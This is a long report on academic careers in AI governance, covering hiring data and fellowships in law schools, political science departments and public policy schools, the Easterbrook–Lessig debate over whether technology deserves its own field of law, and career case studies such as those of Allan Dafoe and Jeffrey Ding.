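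Lawsky counts the hires that people report to her. She told the ABA Journal in *Fewer entry-level law profs hired for tenure-track jobs this year* that she received the reports by email and in blog comments. That article covered a year with 62 reported hires, down from a peak of 167 in 2008. The blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money estimated in 2014 that Lawsky's survey captured about 80% of hires. That percentage may not hold for 2026, but the true number is probably somewhat higher than 108.

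Late reports can also make a year look worse than it was. Lawsky's list had about 50 names at the end of April 2026. Leiter (2026), in *The collapse of the lateral market in law schools during 2025-26*, described this as far below the usual number but warned that the list was probably incomplete, and it more than doubled within a month.

Lateral hiring, in which professors move from one university to another, fell much further. Leiter's list had about 30 names in April, compared with more than 100 the year before. The final version, Leiter Reports' *Lateral hires in law with tenure or on tenure-track, 2025-26* (2026), has 55 names, including several deans and university presidents.

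Leiter assumed that the Trump administration's conflict with universities had made their funding uncertain and left less money for hiring, but he asked his readers for other explanations. One reader, from the University of San Diego, replied that each school's hiring is irregular and that a five-year average would be a better guide. Excess of Democracy (2024), another legal blog, had used Leiter's earlier lists to count 706 lateral hires from 2019 to 2024, or about 118 a year. The total was 68 in 2019 and reached 155 in 2023. The 55 moves in 2025–26 are fewer than even the 2019 total, although the figures may not be exactly comparable because the blog cleaned the earlier lists. Given these counts, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the drop could be due to political pressure or to something else, such as schools having filled their vacancies in the busy years.

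The job market shows some signs of stability for people applying in autumn 2026. The first bulletin of vacancies listed about as many jobs as the year before. Applications to study law had risen by 10.6%, and Leiter expected this to help hiring because almost all law schools depend on tuition fees.

These totals don't show how many schools wanted someone to work on AI. Erwin used Lawsky's data to count environmental lawyers and found 11 new hires in 2022, or 9% of the market. A similar count for AI law would be more useful to a candidate than the overall total. Whoever did it would have to decide how to classify scholars who work on AI but present themselves as specialists in something else, as one side of an old dispute about internet law would advise.

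### Does a technology deserve its own field of law?

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, horse kicks, racing licences and negligent vets. A course that collected them would teach students little, because a sale is mainly a matter of contract and a kick is mainly one of tort, the law of civil wrongs. Students would learn more by studying contract and tort and then applying them to horses.

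Easterbrook's second objection was that lawyers know little about computers, and that scholars who combine two subjects without understanding either very well can do worse than those who keep to one. He also thought people were bad at predicting how technology would develop, so lawmakers should get the general rules right, make property rights clear and let people bargain.

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard, replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999. He agreed that a field should teach something general and argued that internet law did. Law constrains people, but so do social norms, prices and the way people build things, which he called architecture. On the internet the architecture is computer code, and its designers can change it far more easily than anyone can change a city.

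One of Lessig's examples was the sale of pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but website operators in the 1990s could not. A legislature could make every adult prove their age, or it could encourage software companies to offer a browser setting that identifies the user as a child. The browser setting would burden far fewer adults, but a lawyer who looked only at prohibitions and penalties might never think of it. Lessig also warned that a government could use code to restrict people without their noticing who was responsible.

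The same disagreement arises over an AI system that breaks the law while carrying out a task for its user. A follower of Easterbrook would point out that courts have long had rules for harm caused by employees, animals and defective products, and ask which of them fits best. A follower of Lessig would ask whether developers could design the system to refuse illegal tasks, and whether the law should require them to. The two can agree on who pays after an accident but still disagree about whether the design question belongs to tort law or needs scholars who specialise in it.

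On Easterbrook's view, a candidate should apply as a scholar of torts or administrative law who draws her examples from AI. She could then teach a subject that every law school needs, and her career would not depend on how long interest in AI lasts. On Lessig's view, she has the harder task of showing her future colleagues something about AI that they could not have worked out from their own subjects, and she needs enough technical knowledge to be right about it. A second degree in computer science would help her answer Easterbrook's complaint about amateurs, but it would delay her first job.

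Law schools seem to have accepted part of each argument. Leiter's list of 55 lateral moves gives "law & technology" as a field for five people and "AI & law" for a sixth, Arbel. Five of the six also have a traditional subject, such as torts, patents or corporate law. These are Leiter's labels for established professors, so they are weak evidence about entry-level candidates, who may need a traditional subject even more.

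### Two fellowships in AI law

In 2026 two employers advertised law teaching fellowships, or close substitutes, in AI governance: the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank, and the University of Alabama School of Law. A job board lists Alabama's post as a *Law Visiting Professorship*.

| | LawAI's Academic Fellowship | Alabama's AI Risk Governance Fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years, possibly a third | One year, possibly a second |
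| Salary | $130,000 a year | "Nationally competitive", with no figure |
| Teaching | Optional | Part of the job |
| Other duties | At least one month a year in person with LawAI's staff | Organising academic events, helping with media work |
| Background sought | Strong law school record plus further experience | Law degree or a doctorate in a related field |

LawAI offers its fellowship as an alternative to university fellowships. It promises each fellow a mentor from among its affiliated academics, practice interviews, money for research assistants and at least $5,000 a year for travel to conferences and job talks. Fellows who don't teach have more time to write, but LawAI acknowledges that they may want teaching experience for their applications and offers to help them find some. It cannot promise them a place at a university, so they may lack the daily contact with a law faculty that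 university fellows get.

Alabama wants its fellow to help "establish and define a new field of legal scholarship", which puts it on Lessig's side of the dispute. But it lists possible topics mostly by traditional subject, such as constitutional, criminal, antitrust, tax and environmental law. LawAI does much the same, although a few of its topics fit no obvious traditional subject, including "law-following AI" and the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A fellow at either place could write an article that a professor of tax or administrative law would recognise as work in their own field.

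Neither post is very open to people without legal training. Alabama will consider a doctorate in place of a law degree, but it requires every applicant to send a law school transcript. LawAI expects strong performance in law school.

Contract length matters because of the hiring calendar. A fellow who started a one-year contract at Alabama in August 2026 would have to enter the register that month, before writing anything there, to have a professorship by the time the contract ended. If the school renewed her contract, she could apply in August 2027 after a year's work. LawAI's fellows get that year without needing a renewal, and those who need a second attempt at the job market may get an extension if they have performed well and LawAI has the money.

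It is unclear whether Alabama or LawAI has appointed anyone. Alabama advertised its fellowship on 23 April 2026 and hoped for a start in the 2026–27 academic year, according to the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Risk Governance Fellow* (2026). In July, the school's page for the initiative that includes the fellowship, *AI Legal Studies*, still listed no fellow. LawAI accepted applications until 31 July and may let fellows start as late as September 2027.

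Alabama's fellow may also lose her main supporter. Arbel, who leads the initiative, will move to the University of Miami in autumn 2027, according to Leiter's list. The University of Miami School of Law has already welcomed him in *Technology Law*. A fellow who began in 2026 and stayed for a second year would be applying for jobs just after he left. He could still recommend her but could no longer advocate for her within Alabama's law school.

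The University of Texas has filled a comparable post. Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program* lists Kevin Frazier as the school's first AI Innovation and Law Fellow. He has a law degree from Berkeley and a master's in public administration from Harvard, and he clerked for the chief justice of Montana. He had already been an assistant professor at another law school and a senior research fellow at LawAI, a position Arbel holds now. One hire does not show whom the new employers will choose, but beginners may have to compete with people who have already held a faculty job.

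### Who pays, and what LawAI promises

Philanthropic donors pay for LawAI's fellowship. A hiring committee might worry that a fellow chose her conclusions to please the donors, or that LawAI picked her because she already agreed with them. LawAI expects applicants and committees to want reassurance and makes five written commitments. It will not let outside funders direct or veto research or influence the choice of fellows. Fellows choose their own questions, methods and conclusions. They publish without LawAI's approval, do not have to work for its consulting clients, and may criticise LawAI and its funders.

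These strong promises address the most obvious dangers after a scholar is appointed, but they do less about selection. LawAI chooses fellows partly by how well their interests match its own, and it expects AI to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. A scholar who thinks this is exaggerated is free to say so once she has the job, but she may be less likely to apply or to get it. LawAI does welcome a wide range of approaches, including conservative legal thought and critical legal studies. It also discloses that some of its employees have donated to it and may influence hiring, so the promise about funders covers only outside funders.

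LawAI's staff and affiliates will also mentor the fellows, and LawAI decides whether they get a third year. A fellow might avoid criticising the people she needs a reference from, even if none of them would mind. Fellows must also sign a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't cover their scholarship unless that contains LawAI's confidential information.

Much of this also applies to universities, which take money from donors, choose fellows whose interests suit the faculty, and control renewals and references. But a large law school employs professors who disagree with each other, so a fellow who falls out with one can turn to another. LawAI's fellows would have to find that range of opinion among its affiliates or by spending time at a university, which LawAI encourages.

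A hiring committee can judge a fellow better by reading her articles than by looking at who pays her salary. Reading the articles is a weaker test of the whole programme, because each one could be sound even if the fellows as a group neglected questions that LawAI does not care about. Checking for that would require comparing several years of fellows' topics and conclusions with those of university fellows working on AI. The first LawAI fellows have not yet produced the articles needed for this comparison.

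## Political science departments and security studies

Scholars who want to explain why governments accept or refuse foreign inspectors usually apply to political science departments, which require a doctorate and give little weight to a law degree. These departments advertise most of their posts by subfield, and AI governance spans several. Many political scientists also prefer research methods that need data about the past, while much of AI governance concerns the future. Security studies scholars are more used to questions about the future, but their field has few posts of its own.

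### Jobs by subfield

Departments divide posts by subfield largely because of teaching. Someone has to teach the introductory course in comparative politics every year and supervise the doctoral students who specialise in it. When that person retires, the department asks the university for a replacement, and professors in the same subfield usually lead the search.

The American Political Science Association (APSA) publishes a monthly list of open jobs. In August 2026, *Political Science Jobs* (2026) had 224 listings under twelve headings, with no heading for technology or security studies. The table gives the number of listings under seven of the headings and an example of a question about AI that would suit each.

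| Heading | Listings | A question about AI that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative politics | 45 | Why do the European Union and the United States regulate AI differently? |
| American government and politics | 38 | How do AI companies lobby Congress? |
| International relations | 28 | When would rivals accept inspections of data centres? |
| Public policy | 20 | Do reporting rules make developers more careful? |
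| Political theory | 16 | Who should have a say in decisions about advanced AI? |
| Public law | 15 | How far should courts defer to an AI regulator? |
| Methodology | 11 | How accurately can AI systems classify political speeches? |

A scholar who studies how to verify an agreement limiting AI training works partly in international relations, partly in public policy and, if Congress has to approve the agreement, partly in American politics. A hiring committee in international relations may feel that half of her work belongs to other fields. It will compare her with candidates who have spent six years on alliances or civil wars and can teach the introductory course without preparation.

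She can also apply for posts that APSA lists as "Open" or "Other", which had 24 and 18 listings in August 2026. When a department accepts applicants from any subfield, she competes with strong candidates from all of them. The number of "Other" posts rose significantly in spring 2025, according to APSA's *Comparative Visualizations of the 2025 and 2024 Spring Job Markets* (2025), possibly because departments were losing interest in the traditional divisions. The rise did not last. APSA's *eJobs Data* (2026) reported a smaller share of "Other" posts in the first half of the 2025–26 academic year than a year earlier.

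### Causal inference, formal models and the leading journals

Over the past twenty years, political scientists have become stricter about what counts as evidence of causation. In *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 journals between 2003 and 2023. They focused on explanatory quantitative studies and divided most of them into two groups.

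In a "design-based" study, the scholar relies on how people or places came to receive different treatment, for example through random assignment or because a law took effect in one region before another. In a "model-based" study, the scholar adjusts statistically for other differences and has to assume that the adjustment is right. Design-based studies rose from 15% of the explanatory quantitative articles in 2003 to 40% in 2023, while model-based studies fell from 57% to 39%. The design-based studies also received more citations.

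Frontier AI is hard to study this way. Suppose half of the American states required developers to report serious accidents. A scholar could compare how the number of accidents changed in states with and without the law. But developers sell the same systems everywhere, so a company that became more careful because of one state's law would also have fewer accidents in the others. The comparison would then make the law look useless even if it had worked. Scholars cannot yet make such a comparison for a treaty limiting the training of AI systems, because none exists.

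Survey experiments are easier to arrange, and they made up 44% of the design-based studies in 2023. A scholar could ask a sample of voters whether they would support a treaty, describing it with foreign inspectors to a random half and without them to the rest. This would measure how inspections affect public support, but it would not show whether a government would let the inspectors in. Torreblanca and colleagues note that survey experiments change only the information people receive and often measure short-term shifts in attitude.

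The pressure to use these methods varies by subfield. In 2023, 84% of articles on American politics were quantitative, compared with 57% in comparative politics and 27% in international relations. Within international relations, 43% of the explanatory quantitative articles were design-based, so such studies made up at most about 12% of all articles in the subfield. A candidate who studies AI through historical cases is therefore doing ordinary work for international relations. She is more likely to have trouble at the most prestigious departments and with colleagues from other subfields, who also vote on her appointment. Torreblanca and colleagues found that design-based work was concentrated in top journals and among scholars at highly ranked institutions.

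These percentages are approximate, because the language model's classification of an article's research design matched that of human readers only 73% of the time. They also describe what journals published, which is only indirect evidence about whom departments hired.

Some political scientists think the change has gone too far. *Theory before method* (*International Political Science Review*, 2026) argues that the shift rests on a flawed premise and increasingly marginalises qualitative and observational research. Torreblanca and colleagues describe a related worry, that scholars will neglect large historical processes such as democratisation because nothing about them resembles an experiment. The creation of international rules for AI would be such a process.

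Formal models suit the subject better than methods that need data, because they can deal with an agreement that nobody has signed. The scholar sets out mathematically what each side wants and knows, then works out what each would do. A good example is Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, published in the *American Political Science Review*, probably the discipline's most prestigious journal. However, a model's conclusions depend on its assumptions. Coe and Vaynman's model concerns two states, so a scholar studying a government and a company would have to build another.

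Departments pay a lot of attention to where a candidate has published. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) sorted 40 political science journals into four tiers for a benchmark of 200 articles. The top tier contained only the *American Political Science Review*, the *American Journal of Political Science*, the *Journal of Politics* and *International Organization*. Other scholars' lists would differ somewhat, but most would include these four. The first three cover the whole discipline, so an article on AI has to interest reviewers who may never have thought about the subject. An article about data centre inspections would need to become one about secrecy and cooperation, with data centres as the example.

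### Where security studies stands

Most security scholars at American universities work in political science departments, as specialists in international relations, although they have their own journals, such as *International Security* and *Security Studies*. They are used to questions about events that have not happened. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, so scholars of nuclear deterrence rely on crises that ended without one, formal models and records of what leaders feared. Security scholars are therefore unlikely to reject a study of a future AI agreement merely because there are no data on AI agreements. They will also know the earlier research on verification and on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

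But a good reputation in security studies may not be enough for the rest of a department. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* places 13 journals in its top two tiers, and neither *International Security* nor *Security Studies* is among them. The closest is the *Journal of Peace Research*, in the second tier. An article that every deterrence specialist has read may therefore impress a professor of American elections less than an article in the *Journal of Politics*.

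Security studies also suits only part of AI governance. Its scholars mainly study governments and armed forces, so military AI, export controls on chips and arms races fit well. It is less useful for studying how a company decides that a model is safe to release, or how AI affects workers and consumers.

### Why Allan Dafoe planned to wait for tenure

Dafoe, whose 2018 research agenda set out the field's questions, had been interested in AI since he was an undergraduate. He described this interest in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

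He first looked for a discipline that would let him study the subject, and began a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell, which sounded broad enough to include AI and humanity. But the department was more interested in how society shapes science and technology. He wrote his master's thesis on the opposite idea, that technology limits what a society can choose. His case was Japan, whose rulers had tried to shut out the world until American warships forced them to trade.

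Dafoe then moved to political science, where he meant to study AI's effects on work but became interested in why great powers go to war. That became the subject of his doctorate and his early career at Yale. He still talked about AI with friends and reassured them that there was plenty of time, because computers could not beat people at the board game Go. He told himself he would start working on AI "post tenure". In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that played Go better than the best humans. Dafoe decided he could not wait and contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

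Dafoe's plan to wait is good evidence of how the incentives looked to a junior professor at a leading university, although he did not say that anyone had told him to wait or that Yale would have held AI research against him. He was very interested in the subject and already worked on a related one, but still expected to postpone it for years. This is one person's recollection, however, and it dates from before most political scientists had any reason to think about AI.

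Dafoe said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to considered the project important, interesting and worth pursuing. The difficulty was that it did not suit the methods some branches of the discipline prefer. "It's hard to be quantitative about the future," he said, and equally hard to run experiments on it. He wanted the question to determine the method, and compared choosing questions to suit a method to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

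He nevertheless advised students to work within the discipline's habits. They could present AI as an example of a dual-use technology, an emerging technology that governments need to regulate, or an industry that governments want to lead. They could also study earlier attempts at cooperation, such as the failed American plan of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. Few professors researched advanced AI, but he had found several at Oxford and Yale who would supervise students if they framed the topic well.

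The advice partly addresses the problem of method. A scholar cannot test a claim about an AI treaty that does not exist, but she can test a general claim about treaties and then judge whether AI is similar enough for it to apply. Her evidence supports only the general claim, so a reviewer who accepts all of her historical work can still doubt that the claim applies to AI.

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that entering the field was risky for someone in a traditional discipline, but also safe in one respect, because companies, governments and philanthropists all wanted people who understood AI. A political scientist who works on AI and fails to get tenure can therefore find another job more easily than one who works on medieval parliaments. This demand does not make tenure itself more likely, because outside employers don't decide who gets it. Dafoe also had a reason to be encouraging, because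 he was trying to recruit people to his own research centre. But he acknowledged that, while much of the work might be possible in universities, "we just don't know exactly how yet".

### How Jeffrey Ding made AI a question about great powers

Jeffrey Ding, who worked with Dafoe at Oxford during his doctorate there, is an example of how the framing can succeed. In *Jeffrey Ding*, a Stanford profile from his time as a postdoctoral fellow, he described his dissertation as a study of how past technological revolutions influenced the rise and fall of great powers. AI came in at the end, as one technology the findings might apply to.

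Scholars of international relations have debated the rise and fall of great powers for decades. Ding argued that a country gains most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, by spreading them through its whole economy, which takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. He thought a common explanation of how countries overtake their rivals put too much weight on invention. In that explanation, a country dominates the most important new industries by inventing the key products, earns most of the profits and turns the wealth into power.

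Ding tested the argument on cases where the two views lead to different expectations. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing and to a broad supply of mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. To explain why it did not, Ding points to the wider use of computers in the American economy and the greater number of people trained in software. He also studied Britain in the first Industrial Revolution, and he used statistics to compare how countries adopted technology, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's profile *Jeffrey Ding, Ph.D*.

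The framing gave him evidence, since readers could check what he wrote about machine tools without predicting the future of AI. It also gave him a subfield. The areas of expertise listed in his U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation profile include great powers, the political economy of innovation, and emerging technologies and international security, but not AI. A department that hired him could be confident it was getting a scholar of international relations, whatever happened to AI.

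Ding also came through security studies. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation gave him the postdoctoral fellowship, which the university's institute for AI sponsored. He then became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. *International Studies Quarterly* published an article on his theory, and the book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, followed in 2024. According to Hatcher (2026), in *Power Ploy*, he was due to lecture at Ohio Wesleyan University in March 2026 on the book's implications for the "U.S.-China AI Race". If Ding is right, the country that builds the strongest model first may gain less from AI than one whose hospitals, factories and small companies learn to use it.

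The framing leaves out much of what makes frontier AI different from earlier technologies. People fear that an AI system could help a stranger make a biological weapon or act against its owner's instructions, which nobody feared of machine tools. A single system could cause such harm long before the technology had spread. The framing is also of little use for questions about the few companies that build frontier models, such as who should check their safety tests. The theory treats a shortage of skilled people as the main limit on how fast a technology spreads, so the historical cases would be a poorer guide if AI systems could do much of the engineering needed to put them to use.

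Ding has written about AI more directly elsewhere, so this limit comes from the framing rather than his interests. His career is only one case, and he also had an Oxford doctorate, a Stanford fellowship and an established reputation for translating Chinese writing on AI, so we can't tell how much the framing contributed. Other people may have framed AI just as carefully and found no post. Hatcher still gave his title as assistant professor in March 2026, which suggests he did not yet have tenure.

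### Two posts that name AI

Eight years after Dafoe's interview, some departments explicitly recruit AI specialists. Bowdoin College, a small liberal arts college in Maine, advertised a tenure-track post in its Department of Government and Legal Studies. The post starts on 1 July 2027 and is for someone whose research covers the law or regulation of AI, or the use of AI in policy-making. Pennsylvania State University, a large public research university, also advertised a tenure-track post for a scholar of AI and politics in 2026, under the title *Assistant Professor, Political Science*.

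| | Bowdoin | Penn State |
|---|---|---|
| Subfield | Comparative public policy or governance | Any |
| Research on AI | Its law or regulation, or its use in policy-making | Any link between AI and politics, including new research methods |
| Required teaching | Share of the introductory course in comparative politics or international relations | Undergraduate and graduate methodology, including causal inference |
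| Courses a year | Four | Four |
| Degree | Doctorate in political science or a related field | Doctorate in political science or a related field |

Candidates for either post no longer have to hide their subject, as they did in the situation Dafoe described, but they still have to teach conventional political science. At Bowdoin, an expert in AI law who could not teach introductory comparative politics or international relations would be a poor fit. A lawyer without a doctorate would probably not qualify.

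Penn State accepts a wider range of subjects but is stricter about method. Its list of suitable topics includes AI regulation, the geopolitics of AI, disinformation and political violence. The successful candidate must also be able to teach causal inference to doctoral students, which normally takes years of statistical training. That requirement would exclude many scholars who study arms control through archives, even though they could contribute a great deal on the geopolitics of AI. The department therefore chooses among AI specialists partly by standards that Dafoe had found awkward for the subject.

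Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, gave Bowdoin $50 million for an AI initiative, and the gift pays for ten new faculty posts in different disciplines, including this one. The department did not have to give up a post in another subfield to get it, so the advertisement is better evidence of how a college will spend a donor's money than of how political scientists would rank AI governance against their other needs.

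### Counting posts on governing AI

Two advertisements cannot show how many departments want such people. APSA's (2026) report on jobs advertised from January to June counts posts by region, subfield and rank but not by topic. The August job lists for 2025 and 2026 can be compared because they come from the same point in the hiring season and use the same headings. APSA's *Political Science Jobs* (2025) had 189 listings, compared with 224 a year later, although the 2025 total is uncertain because the contents page has no figure for public policy. Comparative politics rose from 23 listings to 45, while international relations stayed at 28.

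These figures do not include a count of AI posts, which would require reading each advertisement. A sensible rule would count an advertisement only if it names AI in the job title or in the research or teaching it asks for. Mentioning the university's new AI institute, or telling applicants not to write their letters with a chatbot, would not be enough. Tenure-track posts should be counted separately because the lists include very different jobs, such as a two-year research post in Copenhagen in the 2025 list and a deanship in Washington in the 2026 list. Each advertisement has its own number, so it is easy to avoid counting one twice.

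The next step would be to sort the AI posts by what the scholar would study. In posts on governing AI, the scholar would research its law, regulation or international politics. In posts on AI as a method, the scholar would use it to study other things, for example by classifying thousands of speeches with a language model. Posts on the political effects of AI, such as disinformation in election campaigns, need a separate category.

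By this rule, Bowdoin's post mainly concerns governing AI, though the college could also appoint someone who studies how welfare agencies use algorithms. Penn State's post fits all three categories, so the department could hire an expert on AI treaties or a statistician with no interest in regulation. A count that treated every mention of AI as demand for AI governance would include both posts and probably exaggerate the opportunities for people who study it.

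### A smaller market

The overall political science job market has been shrinking. Between September 2025 and February 2026, employers posted 503 jobs with APSA, compared with 582 in the same months a year earlier. Tenure-track posts fell from 313 to 265, about 15%. The decline was smaller in the first half of 2026, when total posts fell from 280 to 262 and tenure-track posts from 97 to 93, according to APSA. The United States accounted for 76% of posts in that half-year, down from 80%.

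APSA links the tight market to uncertainty about federal funding, including large changes at the National Science Foundation, which supports political science research. In the preceding year, 2024–25, however, the Midwest Political Science Association's own job board listed 1,188 full-time academic posts in the United States, up 9.4% from 1,086 (MPSA, 2025). The tenure-track share fell, and the growth was in visiting and teaching posts, which usually leave less time for research.

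APSA's *Students on the Job Market*, a survey of 31 institutions with 181 candidates, found a lower placement rate in 2024–25 than in previous years. Candidates who had finished their doctorates did much better than those who had not. That disadvantage is a particular problem for candidates writing about frontier AI, who may be tempted to put off finishing so they can revise their theses as new models appear.

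The 2026–27 hiring season began somewhat better. APSA received an average of seven more job postings a month in May and June 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and tenure-track postings more than doubled between April and May. A department with only one vacancy will still be inclined to replace the colleague who taught an introductory course, so specialists in AI governance may depend heavily on donors who pay for additional positions.

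## Public policy schools

A scholar whose work on AI crosses several subfields of political science may do better at a policy school than in a political science department. Policy schools employ economists, political scientists, lawyers and former officials, and they want research that governments can use, so they have more reason to reward, for example, a report that changed how a ministry buys software.

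Some policy schools have begun to hire faculty for AI governance. By July 2026 Harvard Kennedy School had hired two professors of AI and policy, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026). One of them, Stephen Casper, will teach research methods and electives on AI governance. He is a computer scientist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. Few law schools or political science departments would consider hiring someone with that training.

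Some years later, a policy school still has to decide whether to give such a person tenure. Many schools leave much of that judgement to the candidate's home discipline.

### Three kinds of policy research

Policy analysts compare the options open to a government and recommend one. The European Commission did this in 2021, before it proposed the European Union's AI Act. In its impact assessment, it preferred binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes for other uses, to four alternatives. These were a voluntary label, sector-specific rules, binding rules for high-risk uses alone, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. It had no comparably precise figure for the harm the rules would prevent. Lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

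Scholars of public administration study what happens inside agencies once a policy exists. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer too much to an algorithm's advice. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had recently made them more careful. Because the cases were hypothetical, the experiments are weaker evidence about officials with a real backlog of claims.

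Researchers who study the policy process examine why governments take up some issues and ignore others. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Some emails contained a story and others contained expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject. The experiment measured engagement with the emails, not whether legislators went on to pass laws.

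In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022) examined AI strategies and reports that governments and other organisations had published since 2016. They identified three ways of presenting AI: as a revolution, as a global race, and as a technology whose benefits, risks and responsibilities need balancing. A government that sees AI as a race has a reason to prioritise subsidies over safety tests.

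A policy school can employ people who do all of this work, but policy scholars came to AI fairly late. In 2022, Ulnicane and colleagues noted that most earlier research on AI policy had taken an ethical or philosophical approach. That year Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues introduced five articles on the subject in the *Journal of European Public Policy* with *Governing AI*. They cited 1,459 AI policy measures in the member states of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Committees of the European Parliament still disagreed at the time about what AI was.

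One of the five articles, by Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman, argued that the largest digital platforms were in effect writing the rules for AI, and that governments should regulate them first. Büthe and colleagues concluded from it that it was premature to worry about governing human-level AI. The introduction appeared online on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scholars who come up for tenure in AI policy in the next few years will therefore find few senior policy scholars who have worked on frontier AI for much longer than they have.

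### Who decides on tenure

In 2016, the Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit that works on public service, interviewed deans and senior professors at 33 leading American schools of policy and administration. It asked whether tenure decisions gave equal recognition to research for scholars and research for practitioners. Its *Tenure and Promotion at Schools of Public Affairs* (2017) reports that in 31 of the 34 interviews, respondents said that research for scholars had the advantage, and none said that research for practitioners did.

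Most of those interviewed told junior colleagues to build a conventional record first. One advised them to put off work outside the university until they had tenure. Another had encouraged a young man who had worked at the Treasury to publish in a policy journal, but the man worried that economists would not respect it. He was still writing for his discipline even though he already had a job in a policy school and a senior colleague's support.

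The same interviewees were more positive about fairness between disciplines. In 25 interviews they said their school gave different disciplines an equal chance, and in eight they disagreed. One person thought scholars in emerging fields had a harder time, though not an impossible one. Another had seen senior university officials overturn committee decisions several times, especially in emerging fields. Eleven interviewees described the outside letters as a potential veto.

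These interviews are a decade old, and the Volcker Alliance spoke to people who ran the tenure process, not to those who had failed to get tenure. It also warned that the findings might not represent the whole field. However, the written rules at several schools are consistent with the findings.

In the University of Arizona's *Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* (2021), the School of Government and Public Policy promises "deference to the standards of excellence in the candidate's subfield or discipline." The school counts research reports as scholarship but generally gives more weight to peer-reviewed publications. The director can add committee members from other departments if they know the candidate's field, which would help someone who writes with engineers.

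The University of Virginia's policy school also looks for evaluators from the candidate's discipline. Under the Batten School's *Promotion Guidelines for Tenure-Track Faculty* (2019), three of its tenured professors form a committee, which should reflect both the candidate's discipline and the school's wider interests. If the school has nobody from that discipline, the dean adds someone from elsewhere in the university. An assistant professor gets some credit for an interest in practical policy work. A candidate for full professor needs a substantial record of such work, but that record cannot make up for weak research.

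The Batten School also ignores classified research unless the government has declassified it, so a scholar who tests AI models for an intelligence agency may get little credit for the work. An assistant professor who takes on a demanding public service role, such as a year or two at a government AI institute, can ask for extra time before the tenure decision. The dean and the university's provost must both approve the extension.

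American University's *Department of Public Administration and Policy Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* rank research above teaching and service, and let faculty members base their scholarship in the discipline they trained in. The public policy department at the University of North Carolina does more to reward interdisciplinary work. Under the university's *College of Arts and Sciences* policies, innovative research of this kind should count in a candidate's favour.

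One advantage of deferring to a candidate's discipline is that a legal scholar's articles go to lawyers, who will not fault her for lacking statistical analysis. This works less well for candidates with no obvious discipline, such as a computer scientist who writes about how governments should inspect AI models. The school's choice of letter writers could then affect the decision as much as the candidate's work does.

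### Professors of practice

Policy schools get much of their practical knowledge by hiring former officials on terms separate from those of other faculty. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Joe Biden, is now a professor of the practice at Harvard Kennedy School, where he taught a course on AI and national security in spring 2026. One of his students told the Harvard Gazette that few classes let her discuss export controls with someone who had helped shape them months earlier.

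A post outside the tenure system normally leads to another contract rather than to tenure. Under Columbia University's *Procedures for Appointment and Promotion of Faculty with Modified Titles*, practice faculty serve renewable terms and nobody may propose them for tenure, even if they move to another of the university's schools. Arizona judges its career-track faculty, who are also outside the tenure system, mainly on teaching and service.

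Other practitioners come for shorter periods. In autumn 2026, Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy took on four visiting fellows in technology policy, including a member of the House of Lords and the founder of TechCongress, according to the school's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*.

These arrangements suit people who have already had a career, and they let a school add a course on AI quickly without committing to teach the subject for thirty years. But they also affect tenure decisions, because only tenured professors of sufficient rank vote on tenure at Arizona and Virginia. A former regulator hired this way could say whether a junior colleague's paper would help an agency inspect AI companies, but could not vote on her tenure.

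### Carnegie Mellon's engineers

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh combined the two kinds of experience in another way, by creating a Department of Engineering and Public Policy within its engineering college in the 1970s. The department mainly hires people with technical training and some social scientists, such as psychologists who study how people judge risks. Many of its professors also belong to another department.

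Some public policy professors have worked in government while keeping conventional academic careers. Jon Peha, also a professor of electrical and computer engineering, was chief technologist at the Federal Communications Commission. Lorrie Cranor, also a professor of computer science and a longtime privacy researcher, held the same title at the Federal Trade Commission. A policy school might have hired either of them for that experience as a professor of practice.

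Tenure cases pass through the engineering college, so the people who decide them are used to short technical papers with several authors. The department can also request letters from scholars elsewhere who combine engineering and policy, including some of its former students.

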